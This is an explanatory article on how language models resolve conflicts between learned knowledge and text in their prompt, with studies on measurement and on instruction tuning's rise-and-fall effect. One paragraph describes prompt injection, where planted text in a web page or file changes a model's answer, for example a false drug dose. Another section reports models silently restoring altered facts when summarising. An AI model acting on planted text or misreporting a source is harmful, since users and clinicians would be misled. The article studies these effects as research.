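# How Fine-Tuning Changes Whether Language Models Trust Their Training or Their Context

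## What happens when the text in front of a model contradicts what it learned?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a factual question from what training stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) or from the text it receives at the time of use. These two sources usually agree, but drug guidelines give a clear example of when they don't.

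In 2010 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a single 250 mg injection of ceftriaxone for uncomplicated gonorrhea, together with a gram of oral azithromycin. In 2020 the agency doubled the ceftriaxone and dropped the azithromycin. St. Cyr, Barbee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020* that the share of samples with reduced susceptibility to azithromycin had grown from 0.6% in 2013 to 4.6% in 2018, and that modelling suggested 250 mg of ceftriaxone does not reliably keep blood levels high enough for long enough. A user might paste the new guideline into the prompt of a model whose training text ended in 2019 and ask for the dose, without saying whether to rely on the guideline or on training. The model's weights would favour 250 mg, while the guideline supports 500 mg.

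Today's models have been trained on text that includes the 2020 guideline, so that case no longer applies, but new ones keep arising. *FDA Approves Oral Semaglutide 25 mg (Ozempic pill) for Type 2 Diabetes* (Campbell, 2026) reported on December 3 that a 25 mg tablet had become the highest available dose of the Ozempic pill. A model that finished training before then cannot have learned about the approval in training.

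A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt. Its context is all the text it gets at the time of use: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), documents, examples and the user's message. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two support different answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) calls this a context–memory conflict, to distinguish it from contradictions between documents and inconsistencies within stored knowledge. Context reliance is how often a model gives the answer its context supports when there is a conflict. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the choice matters.

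Text can contradict what a model learned only if the model learned an answer in the first place. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, each followed by a question about the same fact. When asked who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true answer. But the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, never named the right author even without the false statement, so they had no stored answer for it to override.

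### How a transformer draws on both sources

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many "heads", each of which gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Both sources therefore affect the answer by adding to the same sum.

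Copying from the prompt is the simpler process to follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence A B C A B, which should continue with C. Attention heads in an earlier layer mark each token with the one before it. A later head, called an induction head, can then attend to C, the token that followed the first B, and raise its score. This requires no knowledge of what A, B and C mean.

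Recalling a learned fact takes more steps than reading one from the context. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". First, the MLPs in the early layers add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the representation of the subject's last token ("Music"). Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position. Then attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the subject's representation. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Recall therefore uses both MLPs and attention, which the model also uses to read its context.

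*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how recalling a fact competes with copying from the prompt, using prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, the scores for "Apple" and "Google" both grew through the layers, and attention added most of both signals at the final position. The false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The most important attention heads all attended to the false answer in the prompt, whichever answer they favoured. Those that favoured the true answer worked mostly by lowering the false answer's score, and did little to raise the true answer's score.

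That 96% figure should be treated with caution. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that, without the false sentence, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so nearly half the set posed no real conflict. They reproduced the main findings on a properly filtered set. They also found that the false answer's score dropped markedly when the prompt ended in a question instead of repeating the same sentence, which suggests that repetition accounted for part of the original result.

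Attention heads don't divide neatly into some that serve memory and others that serve context, although *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed roughly that, along with a method for pruning the unwanted kind. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) took the four strongest "context heads" in Gemma-2b, as measured on one-sentence contradictions, and tested them on coherent paragraphs making the same false claim. Two of the four then favoured memory. Dotsinski and colleagues also saw far less specialisation among heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2. Where recall happens also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more to it than MLPs do in models built on Qwen.

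Some evidence also suggests that it is easier to push a model toward copying from its context than toward recalling what it learned in training. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) worked with three small models of one to two billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state on irrelevant context and on relevant context, then added scaled copies of that difference while the model ran. A scale of 3 was enough to make the models copy. Making them recall took a scale of 30, worked only when applied at the tokens of the misleading answer, and made the output less fluent.

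In the gonorrhea case, attention can carry "500" over from the pasted guideline, while the model's stored associations with "gonorrhea" and "ceftriaxone" raise the score of "250". Training determines how strong each of these effects is.

### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model's weights are adjusted so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. This stage produces a base model and accounts for most of its parametric knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A base model fine-tuned to follow instructions is called an instruct model.

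Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. Preference training raises the probability of answers that raters preferred relative to answers they rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training raises the average score they get from a reward function, such as a set of software tests. Distillation brings a "student" model's outputs closer to those of a "teacher" model.

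Fine-tuning also requires choosing which numbers to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, replacing each adapted weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are both very thin. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536. Either method works with any of the objectives above, so "LoRA versus SFT" is not a meaningful contrast.

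Developers usually apply several methods in a row, together called post-training. The net effect on knowledge conflicts varies between models, so you can't tell from the fact of fine-tuning alone whether a model came to rely more on its training or on its context. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the share of memorised answers fell by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and by 5 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of the same Ministral-3 models.

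### How hard fine-tuning pushes

Part of the difficulty is that "more fine-tuning" can mean several different things. Fine-tuning intensity covers at least five controls:

- the number of steps, that is, of updates to the weights;
- the number of passes over the data (epochs);
- the learning rate, which scales the size of each update;
- the number of training examples;
- the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model.

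A penalty for diverging from the old model is common in preference training and reinforcement learning, but plain SFT often omits it. With the usual penalty, training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the new and old models' output probabilities, so a large β keeps the new model close to the old one.

These controls have no common scale. The number of steps equals the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size (how many examples go into each update). With batches of 100, training on ten thousand examples once takes 100 steps, and so does training on one thousand examples ten times, but in the second run the model has ten chances to memorise each answer. Doubling the learning rate is also not the same as doubling the steps, and a learning rate that suits LoRA may ruin a model under full fine-tuning.

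Researchers can measure the intensity of fine-tuning by how far a model's weights or outputs have moved. But two models can move equally far in different directions, one towards reading documents closely and the other towards reciting answers. A finding that intensity changed how much a model relies on context is only as clear as its account of which training setting the researchers varied and what they held fixed.

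### Why neither source should always win

Relying on context is sometimes the right behavior, as it is for the gonorrhea dose, because facts change. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model that learned the older fact should follow a prompt that reports the newer one. Outdated medical knowledge can also be persuasive, because the evidence behind it was once good. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 European guideline that advised doctors to consider the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan for advanced urothelial cancer, citing a 27% response rate. The updated guideline keeps this history but no longer presents the drug as a recommended option, so a model could report the trial result accurately and still give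 outdated advice.

Models don't always fully apply an update, even when it is in the prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of its answers and fully incorporated it in 77.9%. The prompts contained both the old recommendation and the new evidence, so some of these failures may come from models blending the two passages rather than relying on what they learned in training.

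*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond to wrong documents by altering the answers in reference texts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 20 mg from memory. It corrected itself to 30 mg when shown the true page, but answered 45 mg when the page was edited to give that dose, and went back to 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg. Its readiness to follow a plausible document led it to both the correct answer and the wrong answer of 45 mg. Across all the questions, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases where only its memory was right, and kept its own wrong answer in 4.1% of cases where only the document was right.

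Newer models remain easy to mislead in this way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some questions were obscure enough that a model may not have learned the answer, but four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even on the best-known subjects. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% when it answered the question before seeing the contradiction.

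The false text may also be deliberate. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page, email or file that the model will read, in order to change its output. The attack depends on the model relying heavily on its context, and a false dose planted this way can look just like a genuine revision.

Whether a model should rely on the text also depends on the task. When summarising a document, it should report what the document states, true or not, but checking the document requires outside knowledge. Sun and colleagues told models to answer from their own knowledge and to treat the accompanying passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Training should therefore aim for a model that weighs how plausible the text is, how strong its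 own knowledge is and what it has been told to do, rather than one that always follows the context or always follows memory.

For whoever runs a model, though, the context is easier to change than the weights. A clinic that uses a chatbot can add a new guideline to its prompt the same afternoon. Changing the weights means gathering data, paying for a training run and testing the model again, and a clinic that rents its model over the internet may have no access to the weights at all. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, counts the cost of retraining among the main obstacles to correcting what a model has stored. If fine-tuning has made a specialised model rely more on its weights, changing the prompt becomes less effective, and it may not be obvious to the clinic whether a prompt alone can still correct the model.

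## How is a model's reliance on its context measured?

To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model harder to correct through its prompt, researchers need to measure its reliance on context before and after fine-tuning. In the basic experiment, they ask the model a question with no supporting text and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a passage before it that supports a different answer, and see which answer the model gives.

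In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan and then asks for Presley's citizenship. They counted whatever a model answered without such a statement as its parametric knowledge, even if it was wrong, because they were studying where answers came from, not whether they were true. For the false statement, they chose answers of the right type to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so that a model repeating one was unlikely to be drawing on memory. All four models mostly gave the answer in the prompt.

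When a model changes its answer after being given a passage, the new answer may not come from the passage, because any added text can disturb recall. To check for this, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares four versions of each question: one with no passage, one with the original passage, one with a passage edited to support another answer, and one with a passage that belongs to a different question. Without the unrelated passage as a control, a model whose recall has been disturbed can look like one that trusts its context. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put one irrelevant passage before questions that ChatGPT had already answered, and the model repeated its learned answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases.

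### Counting the answers

A counterfactual context is a passage written or edited to support an answer other than the one the model learned. Counterfactual accuracy is the share of these conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer, and parametric accuracy is the share in which it gives its learned answer. Third answers, refusals and hedges are classed as "neither".

Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts and gives 60 context answers, 25 learned answers and 15 that are neither. Its counterfactual accuracy is 60% and its parametric accuracy is 25%. Many researchers leave out the "neither" cases, which gives 60/85, or 71%, for the context. The other 29% is the memorization ratio:

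memorization ratio = learned answers / (learned answers + context answers)

If the same model gives 36 context answers, 15 learned answers and 49 that are neither after fine-tuning, the context's share of decided cases is still 71%, although the model gives the passage's answer far less often than before. Someone who saw only the ratio would conclude that nothing had changed. Tighidet and colleagues discarded the "neither" cases. That suited their purpose, which was to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, but it would be a poor choice for tracking a model through training.

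The ratio also can't distinguish a model that drops an answer it learned in training from one that never learned it, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. A "neither" reply scores zero on both accuracies, but it may be the most helpful one if it tells the user that the passage contradicts what the model learned.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

The simplest way to make a counterfactual context is entity substitution, which replaces the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage. Their main model was T5, an early text-to-text model, which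 they fine-tuned on either Natural Questions (a set of search queries) or NewsQA (questions about news articles).

The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the version trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. Many responses matched neither answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that nearly half did not appear in the passage. For example, the model answered "the oiled bird" when asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, though the passage had been edited to say "Chile". Another 12.5% of the 40 were substituted answers that strict matching had missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

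When the model in this experiment answered from memory rather than from its context, it mostly gave answers it had recently seen during fine-tuning. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the Natural Questions training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. A test that avoided the fine-tuning data would therefore have found almost no reliance on memory.

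Entity substitution tends to understate context reliance because it changes the answer but not the surrounding text. In an example from Xie and colleagues, "London" replaces "Washington D.C.", so the passage describes London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The experiment counts this as a memory answer, but the passage still mentions the USA and the monument, and a careful reader might conclude from them that "London" was a mistake. Cruder swaps make the passage even less plausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, on questions close to the training data, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

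Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch. They first collected a model's answer and the background text it gave in support, then chose a rival answer of the same type. ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting the rival answer. A separate model checked that each passage implied its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the tested model changed its answer after reading its own background text. The final test was multiple choice, with "uncertain" as an option.

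With two such passages and nothing in favour of the learned answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% on questions about well-known and obscure entities, so it followed the context in about 96% of decided cases. GPT-4 followed it in about 91%. Both had mostly kept their learned answers when given passages with swapped names. Because the same models were tested on both kinds of passage, this is better evidence for the effect of coherence than a comparison between ChatGPT and Longpre's much older T5. Fouilhé and colleagues later got a similar result with 31 models. Replacing a one-line false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. The increase ranged from 0.01 to 0.57, so the choice of passage can change how models compare.

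The rate also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose from 3.7% to 43%. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its learned answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. By contrast, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a model trained to read many passages at once.

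### FaithEval and harder facts

Models don't always follow a coherent passage. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on long passages with fabricated evidence for false answers to school science questions. One passage argues that wood is magnetic and that this explains why a branch floats. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no passage. When given the fabricated passage and told to use only the information in it, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the same task.

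The difference between this result and Xie's 96% is probably due largely to the facts tested. Xie and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which models kept their learned answer despite a coherent passage, and most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer. FaithEval's counterfactual questions are nearly all about common sense. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models gave the learned answer more often when their memory of a fact was stronger, whether the evidence was direct, paraphrased or indirect.

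In two further FaithEval tasks, which test a different skill, the model should say that the passage lacks the answer or that two documents disagree. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 75.8% on the original passages and 7.4% after Ming and colleagues removed the evidence for the answer. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look out for conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages from 90% to 85%.

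Later test sets cover more situations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes CUB, which includes relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages, and ECHOQA, which adds passages that are useful only when combined with what the model already knows. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a medical test set in which models must compare treatments using counterfactual trial evidence. Other researchers have made datasets specifically to track context reliance during instruction tuning.

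### When the model has already given its answer

In a real conversation, a user often supplies a correction after the model has answered. Jeripity Venkata argues that this is a different situation from reading a document cold, and that much of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from mixing the two. The proposed framework has three "regimes":

- In Regime 1, the model sees a contradicting document and nothing draws attention to its learned answer. The quality of the document should matter most.
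- In Regime 2, the prompt brings up the learned answer as well. The model's certainty about the fact should matter most.
- In Regime 3, the task specifies which source to use. This should outweigh both document quality and certainty.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata divided the study's 450 questions by their subjects' Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Regime 2 had two forms. One restated the model's answer in a single message ("You said..."). The other put the answer in the model's earlier turn, and the user then wrote that a new source contradicted it. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

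| Model | Statement alone | Reminder in one message | Answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Certainty mattered more once the model had answered, as the framework predicts. In the two-turn version, the rate at which Claude followed the statement fell from 95.3% on the most obscure subjects to 71.7% on the best known. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, and Gemini's barely changed. Instructions had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models followed the statement every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, but Llama followed it 50.6% of the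 time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

Counting "neither" answers lowers DeepSeek's rate in the table to 53.4%. In the two-turn version, 25.5% of its responses matched neither answer. Among the rest, it followed the statement about 72% of the time, which is close to Llama's rate, even though their rates in the table differ by 19 points.

The evidence for Regime 1 is weaker than the evidence for the other two. Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence statements throughout and never varied their coherence, so the claim depends on comparing results from Longpre and colleagues with those from Xie and colleagues. That comparison uses a 47% rate of sticking to memory for Longpre and colleagues, but their paper doesn't report that figure. FaithEval also fits the framework poorly, since GPT-4o was given a coherent passage and told to use only that passage, but followed the passage less than half the time. For Regime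 2, only the two-turn prompt included a warning that a new source disagreed, so some of the drop may come from that warning and not from the model having committed itself.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the same knowledge across different tasks. They looked for questions with two documented answers, one that a model consistently accepted and one that it consistently rejected. For example, sources differ on whether people in the village of Kodimunai mostly work in fishing or in fields such as IT and medicine. They prepared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. They used these passages in five tasks: copying out the relevant sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, combining passage and memory, and reporting on two passages that disagree.

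When the task was copying, conflict between the passage and the model's learned answer made little difference. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 on a measure of word overlap when the passage agreed with its learned answer and 81.2 when the passage implausibly contradicted it. But when the model had to pick one of four answers using only the passage, the same change cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 41.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points in the same comparison, so the perfect reliance on context that Jeripity Venkata found with short statements doesn't extend to every passage, even in recent models.

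The length of a passage can also distort the measurement. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation to the plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task. Across models, repeating the unexplained passage until it was about as long as the explained one helped as much or more on the passage-only task. Models may therefore follow a long document partly because it states its claim more often.

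The forcefulness of the prompt's instructions can affect a model's score as much as the passage does. Changing "Answer the question based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8.

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a free-text response matches the expected answer, but the judge's own parametric knowledge can bias its grading. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage claims that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer to whether home treatment is possible was "Yes", and the tested model repeated the passage. GPT-4o, as judge, marked this incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared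 with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, and some of the gap could be ordinary error. Still, a judge that marks answers wrong for repeating false claims will make context reliance look lower than it is, which is a reason to prefer multiple-choice questions or exact matching with a generous list of accepted forms.

### Silent corrections

Question-answering tests can miss cases where a model misreports what a source says. Suppose a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarize it. If the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the description is correct, but the teacher won't see the student's mistake, which a summary should have shown.

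Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, altered names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them, rephrase them or answer questions about them. For each altered detail, they recorded whether the output kept the error, restored the original, contained both or left the detail out. When summarising, GPT-4o silently restored the original in just over 5% of cases, about twice the rate of GPT-4o-mini. The larger Llama models also did this more than the smaller ones. GPT-4o's rate was 11.8% for details in the first quarter of a text and 1% for those in the last quarter, although Wikipedia articles tend to put their most important facts first. A one-line instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

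These alterations have the same weakness as entity substitution. The rest of the article still describes the original person or place, so a model could sometimes work out the correct name from the text alone. A summary can also omit the altered detail, so a low rate of correction doesn't mean that the model reproduced the errors.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A difference between two versions of a model can be attributed to fine-tuning only if the wording, the task, the passage length and the model's prior certainty stayed the same. Wording is hard to hold fixed because instruct models usually need a chat format that base models have never seen. Fine-tuning may also make a model better at following instructions without changing how much it trusts documents. *FutureBench* (2026) includes separate prompts that tell the model to prefer the passage and to check whether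 the passage is reliable, so researchers can see whether a difference persists when the instructions change. Testing both terse and coherent falsehoods also helps, since base and instruct models may respond to them differently.

Most of these studies select questions separately for each model, keeping those it answers consistently. Sun and colleagues kept 177 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so the two models' scores cover different sets of facts. With a fixed set of questions, a passage that contradicted a model's original answer may agree with its answer after fine-tuning. Researchers can avoid this by testing both versions without a passage and comparing them only on questions where their answers match. A narrower measure, evidence bypass, counts how often a model keeps an originally correct answer after the document is changed to support a different one.

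Certainty is the hardest of the four to deal with, because fine-tuning may reduce context reliance by making a model more certain. Comparing only facts on which both versions are equally certain would then remove part of the effect. A clinic that wants to know whether its specialised chatbot will follow a new guideline needs the overall change, unadjusted for certainty. Explaining why the chatbot changed also requires the comparison at equal certainty.

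## Does more instruction tuning make a model follow its context less?

A model's reliance on context can change direction during fine-tuning, so testing it only before and after can miss the change. Goyal, Baek and colleagues first showed this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that the models followed their context more at first and then less, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. They call this rise and later fall context-parametric inversion.

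Researchers had expected instruction tuning to make models follow their context more, because its examples often include material that the model has to use. For example, someone who pastes in an itinerary and asks for the total price of a trip to Hawaii needs an answer based on that itinerary.

### How Goyal and colleagues tracked context reliance

Goyal and colleagues started with three open base models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B. They trained these models for up to two passes over TULU, UltraChat or Alpaca, which are public collections of instructions and responses. Most runs used LoRA at rank 128, but full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on TULU gave the same pattern. The researchers tried two learning rates and kept the one that gave the better benchmark average, as a developer would.

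Every 50 steps, they tested the model for conflicts between context and memory. They also tracked its average score on benchmarks for school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and science reasoning (ARC-Challenge). They built or borrowed three main conflict sets:

- **Altered biographies.** These cover 500 real people. In one, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the Mona Lisa, and the question asks who made the painting. A program swaps the names, which avoids the stray mentions of the original answer that spoil many older test sets.
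- **Invented world events.** ChatGPT wrote passages for 400 questions. In one, an earthquake destroys much of Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The answers appear at varied positions, because Goyal and colleagues found that earlier passages of this kind usually gave the answer at the start, which made the test too easy.
- **Famous quotations.** The user asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to resist writing "fonder". There is no document here, so the context is the user's own request.

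Some of these test items are debatable. A passage about 2030 doesn't strictly contradict the fact that Kabul is the capital now, and the Fermi biography still describes Leonardo da Vinci, with only the name changed. But the items stayed the same throughout a run, so their flaws can't easily explain why one model's score rose and then fell.

The scoring checked separately whether the model's reply contained the context's answer and whether it contained the learned answer. A reply that mentioned both Herat and Kabul would therefore count towards both scores. When the score for context answers fell, it was because more replies left out the context's answer altogether.

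### The rise and fall

During training on TULU, Llama 2's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented events and from 40% to 70% on the quotations before declining on both. Benchmark performance kept improving long after context reliance began to drop. Goyal and colleagues saw the same rise and fall across all three model families and all three training collections, and it persisted when they told the model to answer only from the context.

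More instruction tuning did make Llama 2 follow its context less than it had at its peak, but still slightly more than before tuning. Its context reliance started at 30% and ended at 35%, after falling about 25 points from the peak. Testing only the base model and the finished one would have shown a small gain and missed that fall.

Within a run, each later checkpoint has had both more updates and more examples, so the curves can't separate their effects. They do show that scores can fall without repeated examples, since Llama 2's score on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first pass over TULU.

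This timing is also one reason ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, usually after several passes over the same data. Here the decline began within the first pass, while scores on new benchmark questions were still rising. The decline also doesn't look like ordinary forgetting, in which a model steadily loses skills that its fine-tuning data doesn't use. Context reliance improved before it fell, and the training data included many examples with a context to read.

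A benchmark average that includes reading comprehension could rise while context reliance fell, because SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. A model can answer many of the questions by reading the passage, recalling the fact or both, so its score needn't drop when it relies more on recall. A developer who watched only benchmarks like this one would not notice the change.

### Which training examples cause the fall

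To find the cause, Goyal and colleagues removed different parts of the training data, mostly using Llama 2 and Alpaca.

To check whether the model was just learning the tested facts during fine-tuning, the researchers removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca. They then asked the model about capitals, giving it an invented history with each question that supported a different city (Lyon for France, for instance). Context reliance still rose and fell. The shift in Llama 2 therefore extended to facts that the fine-tuning data no longer covered, whereas the memory answers that Longpre and colleagues saw in T5 came mostly from recent fine-tuning data.

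Training only on the Alpaca examples that include a context didn't prevent the fall. These make up about 30% of the dataset, and many of the rest require only recall, so a shortage of examples with a context was another possible cause. Training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word, didn't prevent the fall either.

Removing examples that the model could answer without their context did largely prevent the decline. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Emmy played. The model can only get the answer from the passage, so Goyal and colleagues call the question context-critical. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, the model may already know the answer and can respond correctly without using the passage.

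They measured this with perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For a target answer of n tokens, with the context removed, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | question, earlier answer tokens))

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives every token 1/100. Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity. When they trained on the rest of Alpaca, context reliance rose and then barely dropped, and on the rest of SQuAD it didn't drop at all.

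The "earlier answer tokens" in the formula matter because, during supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of the target answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, even if its own predictions would have been wrong. If the context names a country and the instruction asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the context for the first name. After that, it can infer the country from the names already in the answer and fill in the rest from memory. So even an example that can't be answered without the context can give the model little practice in using it.

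Removing a quarter of the data also shortens each pass, but the smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the result. Context reliance still fell in the run that kept only examples with a context, even though this removed about 70% of Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to the examples the model can answer from memory. They argue that these examples come to dominate training once the model has learned to handle the context-critical ones.

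Filtering the data led to lower benchmark scores than training on the full Alpaca set. The method also needs data that stores the context separately from the question, which many instruction datasets don't do. Goyal and colleagues also tried adding counterfactual examples and updating only some of the weights, with mixed results.

The 25% cut-off is also relative to one model. An example that is context-critical for Llama 2 may not be for a newer model that has learned more facts, so the same training collection could contain fewer useful examples for the newer model. For instance, if a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on questions about guidelines, and the model already knows most of them from pretraining, attaching the relevant page to each question would do little to teach it to read the page.

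### Has anyone reproduced the rise and fall?

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), which appeared within weeks of the original study, offers related evidence. It reports that several popular open models became worse at finding a piece of information hidden in a long text after instruction tuning with chat formatting.

The test involves no conflict between context and memory, so it doesn't show models switching to learned answers. The same work also found that few examples in commonly used open instruction collections depend on their context, which supports part of Goyal and colleagues' explanation.

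Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) came closest to directly retesting the inversion, and they didn't find it. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for two passes over a newer instruction collection and then gave it preference training. Throughout both stages, the model gave the context's answer about 80% to 90% of the time on Goyal and colleagues' conflict data, with no visible rise and fall.

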